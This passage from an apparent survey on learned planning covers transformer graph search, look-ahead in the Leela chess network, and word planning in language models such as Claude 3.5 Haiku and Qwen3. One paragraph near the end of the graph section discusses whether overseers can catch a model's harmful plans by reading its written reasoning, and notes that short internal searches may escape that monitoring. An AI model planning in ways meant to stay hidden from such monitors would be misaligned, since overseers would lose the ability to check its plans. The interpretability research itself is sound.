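The Sokoban network can run its layers again when a level needs more computation. A transformer applies each layer only once per forward pass, so it has to finish any search in that pass within a fixed number of layers.

Researchers have measured how far transformers can search by giving them graphs. In most of these experiments, the input lists the edges of a graph the network has never seen, a start and a goal. The network has to output the next vertex (node) on a path from the start to the goal. The graph is therefore in the activations, unlike in the experiments on stored routes, where it was in the weights.

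### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, worked out how a small network finds paths through trees. The network had six layers and 1.2 million weights and was trained on 150,000 binary trees with 16 nodes each. Its task was to output the path from the root to a given leaf, one node per forward pass. It output the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

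Each edge appears in the input as two tokens, the parent and then the child. The first layer copies the parent's identity to the child's position, and copies the goal to the last position, where the network produces its answer. Each later layer can look up a node among the children and fetch its parent. If the goal is G, its parent C and its grandparent B, the second layer fetches C and the third fetches B. Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining. Six layers can climb five edges this way.

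One test of this account replaced the output of one layer's attention with its output on a different tree, which had the same node at the height the layer was supposed to have reached. If the account is right, the swap should make no difference, and the network kept almost all of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions whose content it doesn't need, such as the commas in the input. If the last position holds the path from B to G and a comma holds the path from A to B, a later layer can join them. Swapping the stored partial paths for those of another tree had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, but a significant effect beyond five. In hard cases, the network falls back on favoring children that aren't leaves.

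Trees are an easy case for this method. Every node has only one parent, so the way up from the goal never forks.

### Merging paths

In a general directed graph, paths can branch both forward and backward. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on directed graphs without cycles and found that the models searched mainly by joining partial paths. The input position for each vertex stores the set of vertices it can reach. In each layer, attention finds a vertex at the boundary of this set and copies that vertex's set, and the two sets merge. Saparov and colleagues think this happens for all vertices in parallel.

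Suppose the graph contains the path 0 → 1 → 2 → … → 8. After one layer reads the edges, every set extends one step.

| Stage | Set stored at vertex 0 | Set stored at vertex 4 | Steps covered from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges read | 0 and 1 | 4 and 5 | 1 |
| First merge | 0 to 2 | 4 to 6 | 2 |
| Second merge | 0 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 4 |
| Third merge | 0 to 8 | 4 to 8 | 8 |

In the third merge, vertex 0 copies vertex 4's set, which already extends to vertex 8. If every merge joins the largest sets available, *m* merges cover 2*ᵐ* steps. A six-layer network that uses one layer to read the edges and the other five to merge could cover 32 steps.

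The same method works backwards, with each vertex storing the vertices that lead to it. This makes the first move easy to choose. If vertex 0 also has an edge to a dead end, the set stored at the goal contains vertex 1 but not the dead end.

One of the trained networks followed this backward scheme closely. In nine-step searches, vertices along the path copied mainly from the vertex one step back in the first two layers, two steps back in the third and four steps back in the fourth. A second network seemed to search backwards in some layers and forwards in others.

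### Finding the merges in a trained network

These networks had six layers with one attention head each and accepted graphs of up to 41 vertices. They trained on 883 million examples, which a program generated during training.

To identify the algorithm, Saparov and colleagues took one input at a time and set each attention weight first to zero and then to a large value. They kept the operations that affected the output or another important operation. They then altered vertex numbers and positions in the input to find out what information each operation depended on, and linked the operations into a diagram of the computation. They counted an input as explained only if every vertex on the path was connected to the output by an unbroken chain of merges.

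Path merging explained almost all the examples in the trained networks, and the method didn't detect it in an untrained network. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that other algorithms or shortcuts may still run alongside it on some inputs.

Many of the merges joined smaller sets than they could have. The longest searches in training had 20 steps, and the network had more layers than it needed for them, so training did not reward it for doubling its reach with every merge. This helps explain why a network trained on searches of up to 12 steps could also handle searches of 13 and 14 steps, but not longer ones.

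### How far the layers can reach

Each layer can sometimes more than double the search distance. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can perfectly determine which pairs of nodes in an undirected graph have a path between them, if no two connected nodes are more than 3*ᴸ* steps apart. If its weights are non-negative, it must fail on some graph where two connected nodes are 3*ᴸ* + 1 steps apart.

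The reach triples because attention can match two nodes whose sets overlap. If each set has a radius of *r* steps, the nodes can be 2*r* apart, so copying one node's set to the other extends the other's reach to 3*r*. This requires edges that run both ways, because in a directed graph two nodes that both lead to a third may have no path between them.

The trained networks closely matched the theory, even though the researchers hadn't forced the weights to be non-negative. Two-layer networks were reliable up to 9 steps and three-layer networks up to 27.

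Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer with *d* layers can determine whether a path leads from one vertex to another in any directed graph of up to 2^((*d* − 20)/2) vertices. Forty layers are enough for 1,024 vertices, and every two more layers double that number. Depth probably has to grow with the size of the graph. According to *Let Me Think!* (2025), a common conjecture in complexity theory implies that no fixed number of layers is enough for graphs of every size, unless the network writes out intermediate steps or its size grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the graph.

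### What the training graphs have to contain

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Saparov and colleagues measured the difficulty of a graph by how many steps a network must search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones. In graphs with randomly placed edges, that number is nearly always one or two. A network trained on such graphs did badly on longer searches, even those of five steps, although its training data included a few.

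In another set of graphs, the balanced set, searches of every length from 1 to 20 were equally common and extra edges made simple shortcuts useless. A network trained on these graphs was nearly perfect on every kind of graph tested. A network trained on star-shaped graphs, like those in the path-star task, did reasonably well on the balanced graphs but worse on the random ones.

Training on graphs that are too hard for a network can also teach it an unreliable shortcut. Ye and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on random graphs with 20 nodes, and it was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. But it failed almost completely on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, although two layers can cover the longest distance in a chain, which is nine steps. Some training graphs had longer distances that the network couldn't cover, so it did better by predicting that two nodes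 are connected if both have many edges.

When the researchers left graphs with distances of more than nine steps out of the training data, the same kind of network learned a method that worked on the chains. In their tests on the simplified transformer, a small share of harder graphs did no harm, but without graphs at the limit, the network failed to generalise to distances longer than it had seen.

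### Larger graphs and larger models

Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer networks for each maximum graph size, with different random starting weights and 236 million examples per network. Even with balanced training data, the share of networks that learned the task fell towards zero as the maximum size grew.

Making the network bigger didn't solve the problem. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, larger networks reached mediocre performance sooner, but a network's size had no clear relation to how much training it needed to master the task. The program could generate as many new examples as needed, so a shortage of varied data can't explain the failures. Longer training might still have helped some of the failed runs, and Saparov and colleagues leave open whether much larger models would do better.

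The effect of model size may also depend on the shape of the graph. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that, among networks that had to learn a graph's connections from training examples, larger ones did better on grids but still struggled with graphs made of many separate chains.

### Any start and any goal

In the path-finding tasks, the graph, the start and the goal are all inputs. Saparov and colleagues also shuffle the vertex numbers in every example, so the network can't store a table of routes in its weights. A graph of 41 vertices without cycles has up to 820 start-goal pairs connected by a path, and the network has to handle them all with the same weights. A network that has mastered the task is therefore goal-agnostic within these graphs, although it returns a plan only one step at a time.

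Backward chaining starts from the goal, so the network must repeat the search for each new goal. In path merging, the sets depend only on the graph. If the network computes them for every vertex, it needs the goal only to select which part of the result to use, so changing the goal late in the forward pass should be enough to redirect the network.

Every goal is a single vertex to reach. A user could get a route from 0 to 8 through 5 by running the network twice, first from 0 with 5 as the goal and then from 5 with 8 as the goal. The input format can't represent a goal such as "visit every vertex with an even number."

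The vertices can represent things other than places. Saparov and colleagues rewrote each edge as a sentence such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", so finding a path meant finding a proof. Networks trained on these sentences learned in much the same way and also had more trouble as the graphs grew. But the input has to list every edge. In a world with too many states to list, a planner would have to work out the possible moves from rules.

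### Depth-first search in written steps

A transformer can get around the limit on layers by writing out intermediate steps. A six-layer network that writes 20 steps has run 120 layers in sequence. The text also serves as a memory of what the network has already tried.

Depth-first search suits this format. From the current vertex, it moves to an unvisited child. If there is none, it goes back to the vertex it came from and tries another branch. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) worked out how many layers a transformer needs to choose each of these moves.

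Their measure is the representation size, which is the number of attention heads multiplied by the length of the list of numbers at each position and by the bits per number. It limits how much information one layer can deliver to a single position. For a dense graph with *N* vertices, they proved that a one-layer transformer needs a representation size of order *N*². With two layers, order *N* log *N* is enough. For 100 vertices, *N*² is 10,000 and *N* log₂ *N* is about 664, although the formulas leave out constant factors. The two-layer network doesn't necessarily have fewer weights or run faster.

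A single layer has trouble even when the current vertex has only one child. Each edge appears as separate source and target tokens that no earlier layer has combined, so the layer can't pick out the target that belongs to the current vertex. It would have to combine information about all the edges, and a dense graph has about *N*² of them.

In a two-layer network, the first layer copies each edge's source to its target's position, as in Brinkmann and colleagues' network. The second layer has a forward attention head and a backward one. Suppose the forward head gives 2 points to each child of the current vertex and subtracts 2 if the child is already in the written text. The backward head gives 1 point to the vertex from which the search first reached the current one. An unvisited child then scores 2, the vertex to go back to scores 1 and a visited child scores 0. Picking the highest-scoring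 vertex at every step produces a depth-first search.

With more layers, a transformer can look further ahead. For *k* ≥ 3, Ma and Sojoudi constructed a *k*-layer transformer that checks before each move whether the goal is within 2^(*k* − 3) steps of an unvisited child. The check reaches one step beyond the child with three layers, eight steps with six layers and 128 steps with ten. If several children pass, the network takes the first in a fixed order. Because the check gives only a yes or no for each child, the network's path may not be the shortest. The result also doesn't show that the whole search becomes exponentially faster.

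Ma and Sojoudi also proved that training can produce the two-layer search, under strong assumptions. They built the first layer by hand and kept it fixed. In the second, they trained only the weights that determine where attention goes, starting from specially chosen values. Each training example showed the correct search step by step on the same small graph, and the examples covered every possible numbering of its vertices. Under these conditions, the network learns to make valid moves on every graph with the same number of vertices.

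The 16-vertex experiment matched the predicted learning rates on 300 random graphs. The proof about training doesn't cover the deeper networks with look-ahead, so it is unknown whether training would produce that construction.

One layer can be enough if the graph is a tree. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer that writes out the path from the goal to the root, and another that finds the path from the root to the goal in two stages. This is consistent with Ma and Sojoudi's lower bound, because a tree has fewer edges than nodes.

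### One pass or many

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) compared the two ways of searching on star-shaped graphs. The network has to output the first vertex on the chain that leads to the goal. Each training run used chains of a single length and gave the network no guidance on the intermediate steps.

A small eight-layer transformer learned to search chains of up to three steps in one forward pass, and adding layers didn't help. The large language models GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after further training on the task. GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model that Xu and colleagues couldn't train, reached seven steps with examples in the prompt. These limits are generous because a model only had to do detectably better than guessing.

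Language models trained directly on six-step chains never did better than guessing, but some models trained on shorter chains could search up to eight steps. So part of the difficulty is learning the search method. When models failed on longer chains, many of their wrong answers were vertices further along the right chain, as if they had worked backwards from the goal and stopped too soon.

Saparov and colleagues' small network could search 20 steps in one pass because its training mixed short and long searches. It learned to merge paths over two steps, and could then repeat the operation to cover four. Xu and colleagues' networks were trained on one fixed length, so a method that worked for only three steps did not lower the loss on a five-step chain. Their results are therefore better evidence of what a network is likely to learn from training on one fixed length than of what a transformer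 could do after better training.

The same kind of task became easy when Xu and colleagues taught models to write out the path backwards from the goal. The models learned to search chains of 20 steps within 20 training updates. By gradually removing the written steps, the researchers then trained the small transformer to search six steps in one pass when there were only two chains, twice as far as it had managed without this training.

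Writing out steps isn't a complete solution. Saparov and colleagues trained networks on depth-first search and found that three layers were enough for all the graph sizes they tried. But learning got harder as the graphs grew, and larger networks needed more computation to learn the task. They split each step into two parts, selecting a visited vertex that still has an unvisited child and then naming that child. On large graphs, the networks did well on the first part and poorly on the second. Following a star-shaped graph back from the goal is simpler, because every vertex on the way has only one predecessor and the network has no failed branches to track.

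The difference between searching in one pass and searching in written steps matters for AI safety because people can read the written steps. If a model can't plan far ahead in one pass, it has to write out long plans, and an overseer might notice a harmful one. Xu and colleagues see their results as support for this kind of monitoring. But real tasks, unlike star-shaped graphs, often contain hints about the right direction, and a model with good heuristics or stored solutions can manage with a much shorter search.

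## Look-ahead in a chess network, and what overrides it

Researchers designed the path-finding tasks to study search, whereas Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine built to win games. Its network can choose strong moves in a single forward pass, and there is evidence of look-ahead within that pass. In thousands of positions, the winning move ranks first partway through the network but not at the end.

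### Compressing a search into one pass

Leela follows the method of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The full engine combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, an external program that explores possible continuations. The network's policy head gives a probability for each legal move, and its value head predicts the outcome of the game. The search visits a move more often if the policy head gives it a high probability or if it leads to positions with good values. The engine then plays the move with the most visits.

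Training teaches the policy head to predict how the search will divide its visits. If *N*(*a*) is the number of visits to move *a*, the target is

π(*a*) = *N*(*a*) / Σ *N*(*b*),

where the sum runs over all legal moves *b*. Training lowers the loss −Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*), where *p*(*a*) is the network's own probability. Suppose the search gives 700 of 1,000 visits to a knight sacrifice, 200 to a quiet move and 100 to a capture, while the network gave them probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The loss is 1.83, and it falls to 0.80 if the network learns to output 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

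A chess network's policy head does a form of amortised planning. Training compresses the results of many past searches into the network, so that one forward pass approximates the result of a new search. A sacrifice may look bad until a search finds the follow-up several moves later, but a trained network can give it a high probability immediately. This is why the policy head still plays well without search.

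Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, report a rating of over 2600 for such a network on the chess site Lichess. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, call these networks master-strength rather than grandmaster-strength because ratings depend heavily on the opponents. One similar network was rated 2895 against people online but 2299 in a tournament against chess engines.

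They also measured how well BT4, a newer Leela network, solves forced mates without search. The network had to choose a correct move at every step of the solution, using a new forward pass for each move.

| Moves to mate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved (per cent) | 99.94 | 98.8 | 92.6 | 77.2 | 58.0 |

The compression is therefore very good for short mates and much less complete for long ones. Miłosz and colleagues add that imitating a search isn't quite the right training for playing without one, because visit counts are only a noisy guide to the best move and a network playing alone reaches different positions from those in the training games.

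Amortised planning can work by recognising patterns, by looking ahead within the layers, or both. Leela's training target doesn't include future moves, so the network would have to develop look-ahead by itself. Researchers can also train for look-ahead directly. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to generate several future moves and positions before choosing a move. Its move matched Stockfish's in 41 per cent of test positions, compared with 22 per cent for a network trained only to predict the next move. When it generated future moves without the positions, the match rate fell to 15 per cent.

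### Traces of a future move

Jenner and colleagues studied a Leela network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights that treats each of the board's 64 squares as one position in its input. It scores a move using only the final activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands. The researchers guessed that the network would also store information about later moves at the squares those moves involve.

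In one of the puzzles used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, the activations on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept the about 22,500 that the main network solved but a weaker version of Leela did not. They altered each position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, in a way that changed the main network's output a lot but the weaker network's very little. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time.

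The landing square of the third move was unusually important. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most sensitive of the 61 other squares in each puzzle (leaving out the first move's landing square and the altered square) lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's, which in the example would be from h4 to g6. The researchers set this connection to zero, changing just one of about 1.5 million attention values in the network. The log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10 per cent of puzzles. Removing the head's 4,095 other connections had a much smaller effect.

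Other heads seem to compute what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. They blocked the heads for whichever of these pieces made the third move from carrying information away from the square it landed on. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles that continued beyond the third move. Blocking the heads for a different piece had little effect.

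A probe that was given the first move's landing square identified the third move's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy. It scored pairs of squares by comparing their activations. The same probe reached only 15 per cent on an untrained network.

Together, these results are strong evidence that the network uses information about a future move. The 92 per cent figure applies only to difficult puzzles that have one best line and that the network had already solved, so it doesn't measure how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play. The experiments also followed one line at a time and didn't test whether the network compares several lines.

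### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined the same network on longer puzzles and found information about the fifth and seventh moves. Each player's turn counts as a move, so the seventh move is the player's own fourth. Probe accuracy dropped for moves further ahead and was low for the seventh, but still higher than for an untrained network.

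The mechanism depends heavily on the kind of position. The layer-12 head that Jenner and colleagues found matters most when the opponent captures the first piece on the square where it landed, as in the example with the knight. When the first three moves all land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. The layer-12 head also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer is more active in other lines.

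The network seems to reuse some of this machinery for moves at different distances ahead. A capture on the square where a piece has just landed, followed by a move elsewhere, has similar effects whether it happens on moves 1 to 3 or on moves 3 to 5. Cruz takes this as a sign of general mechanisms that recognise patterns at any point in a line.

To test whether the network considers alternatives, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good lines, each with a probability of about one half. Disrupting the third move's landing square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as expected if it considers where both lines lead. But Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

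### Decoding each layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tracked how the network's preferred move changes from layer to layer. They used the logit lens, which applies a network's output head to the activations of an earlier layer. This is difficult in Leela because the network rescales the residual stream after every addition, and the output head was trained on activations that had gone through all of the rescaling. They therefore let the activations continue to the end, but zeroed everything that later attention and feed-forward components would add. They kept the rescaling, without its constant offsets, and applied the policy head to all 64 squares.

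Each layer therefore yields a complete chess policy that can play games on its own. In a tournament between these policies, the one decoded from the input had an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) of 351. The rating rose to 993 after six layers but only to 1117 after 12. It then rose to 1356, 1670 and 2268 over the last three layers.

The network's preferred moves change across its layers rather than simply becoming more certain. In one mate-in-two puzzle, it first favoured queen moves, then captures, then checks, then a quiet rook move, and only at the end the correct knight sacrifice. Each stage matches a familiar rule of thumb.

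A decoded move is the one the output head would rank highest if the later layers added nothing. It isn't necessarily a choice the network has made at that point. With 15 earlier policies to check, at least one might match the right move by chance.

### Winning moves that the last layer drops

In many puzzles, an earlier layer had the correct solution but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 solved ones. To exclude lucky guesses, they also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the earlier moves had been played.

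About 87 per cent of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and most began with a check or a capture. In 68 per cent of the puzzles, the network chose a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate, many within two of the player's own moves.

In 63 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move was still the top choice after the attention part of the last layer, so only the final feed-forward component could have displaced it. This makes luck in an early layer an unlikely explanation for most of the cases.

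To check whether look-ahead had failed, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square was again unusually important, and cutting the connection in layer 12 again reduced the odds of the correct move. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the cut reduced the probability of the winning move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. Probes found the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. The look-ahead mechanism still works in these positions, perhaps slightly less well, but it doesn't determine the final choice.

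The researchers also considered whether the network was only doing what it was trained to do. They ran the original self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, and on average it gave 93 per cent of its visits to the correct move, so the target would have been the winning move if these positions had come up in training. In 78 per cent of the puzzles, the next-to-last layer's policy was closer to that target than the final layer's policy.

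### Steering away from safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the final layers prefer safe moves. They used formulas from an old version of Stockfish that score features of a position, such as the safety of the king. If *c*(*s*) is the score for one feature in position *s*, the preference of layer ℓ for that feature is

Δ*c* = Σ π_ℓ(*m*) · [*c*(*s*_m) − *c*(*s*)],

where π_ℓ(*m*) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to move *m*, and *s*_m is the position after that move. For example, if a layer gives a probability of 0.7 to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 0.3 to one that worsens it by 40, its preference is 14 − 12 = 2. Early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. Later layers put more weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

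The researchers then computed a direction in which to change the activations so that the network would give less weight to the opponent's threats. They averaged this direction over positions from ordinary games and applied it at the next-to-last layer, scaled to half the typical length of the activations there. This edit recovered 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

The 71.7 per cent figure doesn't measure how many solutions the edit might spoil, because the network had already failed all of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same edit and lost 129 that it had previously solved. Random directions helped much less. But with the edit, the network also solved 34 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved, compared with 62 per cent of the forgotten ones in this set. So besides restoring discarded solutions, the edit makes the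 network more aggressive, which helps it solve puzzles. There is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the override, but Sandmann and colleagues don't know how the network implements it.

The final layer is also very useful in ordinary games. Its policy is rated about 600 points above that of the layer before it, which corresponds to an expected score of about 97 per cent. Miłosz and colleagues found a related trade-off in BT4. Further training on puzzles alone raised its accuracy from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent but lowered its rating by about 260 points, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original. Self-play that kept the network close to its original policy raised accuracy to 94.9 per cent without weakening its play. In 71 per cent of the original network's failures, the winning move was its second choice.

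Finding the look-ahead mechanism in a network that also uses heuristics isn't enough to predict what the network will do. The network may have computed the right move even when it plays a wrong one. Heuristics adapted to winning could also interfere with a new goal, as in the Stockfish objection to retargeting, though here they would do so by overriding the look-ahead.

### Separate pathways for candidate moves

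Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to follow the computation through all of BT4. They trained a simpler module to imitate each attention and feed-forward component, with only a few of the module's features active at a time. Many of these features have a clear meaning, such as "one of the player's own pawns is here" or "an enemy rook defends this square". For a given move, the researchers removed one feature at a time and measured how the move's probability changed. They then linked the influential features by their effects on one another and called the result a reasoning pathway.

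The pathways for the network's two top-rated moves were largely separate. Lin and colleagues took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number of features in both sets by the number in either set. The average overlap was 7 per cent, or about 13 shared features. It was under 2 per cent when the network rated one move clearly higher, and about 14 per cent when both moves started from the same square.

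This fits Cruz's finding that the network processes several lines at once. However, the output head computes each move's score from that move's start and end squares, which would encourage separate pathways even if the network only recognised patterns. Separate pathways also aren't evidence that the network compares where two lines lead.

The main example is a position where White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8 per cent. The network represented much of the relevant information. Three attention features encoded that White's bishop on d3 covers h7, and weakening them strongly enough reduced the mating move's probability to 0.7 per cent. Another feature marked the squares that Black's rook defends, and correctly excluded h7. When the researchers copied that feature to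 h7, as if the rook did defend it, the mating move's probability fell to 9.3 per cent.

Lin and colleagues traced the mistake to a white pawn on g2 that has no part in the checkmate. When they removed the feature that detects this pawn, the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6 per cent. They conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence, much as in the forgotten puzzles, although this account covers only one position. Such errors are rare. In Miłosz and colleagues' test, BT4 found 99.94 per cent of the 20,000 mates in one and missed about 12, whereas a program that checked every legal move for mate would miss none.

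### Unfamiliar boards and changed rules

If a network has only memorised tactics, it should do badly on boards unlike those in training. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested this with a different network, a 270-million-weight transformer trained to imitate Stockfish's moves. They removed all training positions in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game (three queens, for example) or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on such positions, and on extreme boards with up to 15 white knights.

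| Test positions | Legal moves (per cent) | Same first choice as Stockfish (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100 | 70.5 |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6 | 67.7 |
| Familiar game positions | 100 | 56.3 |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Boards full of knights and rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 |

The network solved 54.7 per cent of the unfamiliar puzzles from start to finish, compared with 58.8 per cent of the familiar ones, so its tactical knowledge isn't limited to positions it has seen. It mostly played legal moves even on the extreme boards, but its choices were poor by Stockfish's standards. Agreement with Stockfish is a rough measure on boards with so much extra material, because many different moves may win.

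Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play whole games. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960, where the pieces on the back rank start in a random order. Stockfish searches in the same way from either starting position, so unfamiliar openings weaken its play less. On Lichess, where many opponents also rely on opening knowledge, the network's ratings in standard chess and Chess960 were almost the same.

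In a variant called Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king. White still has to checkmate, but Black wins by capturing every white piece. The network came last, behind five weakened versions of an engine that knows the rules of the variant. It won 31 of 250 games as White. (For Black, the text of the paper gives 76 wins, but its table of results implies 45.)

Black's goal in Horde is new, but the network's only input was the board, so there was no way to specify that goal. A habit of capturing pieces, which is useful in ordinary chess, could explain its wins as Black. The experiment therefore tests how well old habits suit a new goal. It can't show whether the network could plan for that goal if someone specified it.

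### Search or tactical patterns

A large collection of tactical patterns could produce many of the same results. Suppose a network has learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 often works when a pawn must capture and a rook can then reach h4. Recognising this pattern might change the activations at h4 as well as g6, and a probe could read the rook move from them. Altering the activations at h4 would also affect the choice of the knight move, because the pattern requires the rook move. The network could do all this without generating the position after the capture.

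The patterns would have to be quite general, though. The heads that follow the moves of each piece work from many different squares, and some of the same components handle both near and distant moves. These findings fit a network that builds short sequences of moves from reusable parts better than one that stores a separate entry for every tactic. However, the dependence on the type of position and the separate mechanisms for checkmates are evidence for more specialised patterns.

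The case for search is weaker than in the Sokoban network, where researchers could read from the weights how the network extends routes, chooses between them and backs out of dead ends. For Leela, nobody has found a comparable rule for extending a line of play, or an operation like the path merging in the graph networks. A chess search also has to consider the opponent's best reply. Probes can read some information about the opponent's moves, but changing the activations on the squares involved in those moves had little direct effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest this may be because the replies in their puzzles were mostly obvious, or because suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move worse.

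The evidence supports a limited form of look-ahead, in which the network represents likely future moves and uses them to choose the present one. It doesn't establish a general procedure that generates lines, evaluates their final positions and picks the best. The separate pathways and the puzzles with two good lines suggest that the network processes several candidate lines in parallel, but the final choice also depends on heuristics that can discard a winning line.

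None of these experiments tests whether the planner can pursue a different goal. Leela's training always rewards winning under the same rules, so its look-ahead, its value head and its preference for safety could all be specific to that goal. Steering changed how heavily the network weighed danger, but the researchers still judged the result by whether it found the winning move. A test of retargeting would have to give the network a different goal, such as losing as quickly as possible or keeping a particular pawn, and check whether its look-ahead found moves that achieved it.

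## Planning inside language models

A language model can take as input any goal that a user can put into words, such as "lose as quickly as possible" or "visit every square in column B". This is a broader range of goals than any other system discussed so far accepts. Leela's only input is the board, so users can't give it either of these goals.

A language model that accepts many kinds of goals may not have a planner that works for all of them. It can also plan in writing, where each step adds computation, so this section is about how much it plans in its activations before it writes anything. The activations might represent a word the model will write later, contain a planned sequence of actions, or contain machinery that can plan for any goal the user states. Each possibility needs its own evidence, and most research so far is about future words.

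### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised, starting a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could have picked the rhyme first and written the line to fit.

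The researchers used a transcoder with 30 million features, which imitates the model's feed-forward components much as Lin and colleagues' modules did for the chess network BT4. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers suppressed these features and switched on one for "green", which they had found in another poem. This intervention affected the last word only when they made it at the line break.

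The "rabbit" features also affected the words in between. They activated features for comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting the features for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in the injected word 70 per cent of the time.

This is strong evidence that the model sometimes chooses a word in advance and writes towards it. It is less clear how often it does so. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are the successes.

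### When a future word counts as a plan

A probe that can predict a later word isn't enough to show planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, but the task requires no planning. They therefore define latent planning by two causal conditions on an internal representation of a word or concept:

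- forward planning: the representation causes the model to write that word at some point after the next word;
- backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write a context in which the word fits.

In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would meet the first condition but probably not the second, because the model would write "is" with or without that representation. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar definition, in which a feature must encode a future word and influence the words that lead up to it.

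Hanna and Ameisen's main example is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because the word after it is "accountant". A model that ignores the later word will do best by guessing "a", which is more common.

In Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, the prompt activates features for "accountant", which activate features that promote the word "an". The model then writes "an", followed by "accountant". When the researchers set these and similar features to zero, the model became worse at predicting "an". In cases where it had incorrectly predicted "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a". Multiplying random features didn't help.

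Much of the planning features' influence passes through the features for "a" and "an". The researchers tested whether the "accountant" features might instead raise the score of "an" directly, just because the two words often go together. They changed the planning features while holding all the others fixed. The effects were much weaker, and amplifying the planning features now did harm as often as good.

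The example meets both conditions, but the plan reaches only one word beyond the next.

### Larger models plan more, but not far

Hanna and Ameisen compared five Qwen3 models. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, always produced "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion weights sometimes correctly produced "an", and the 14-billion-weight model did so in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required "an".

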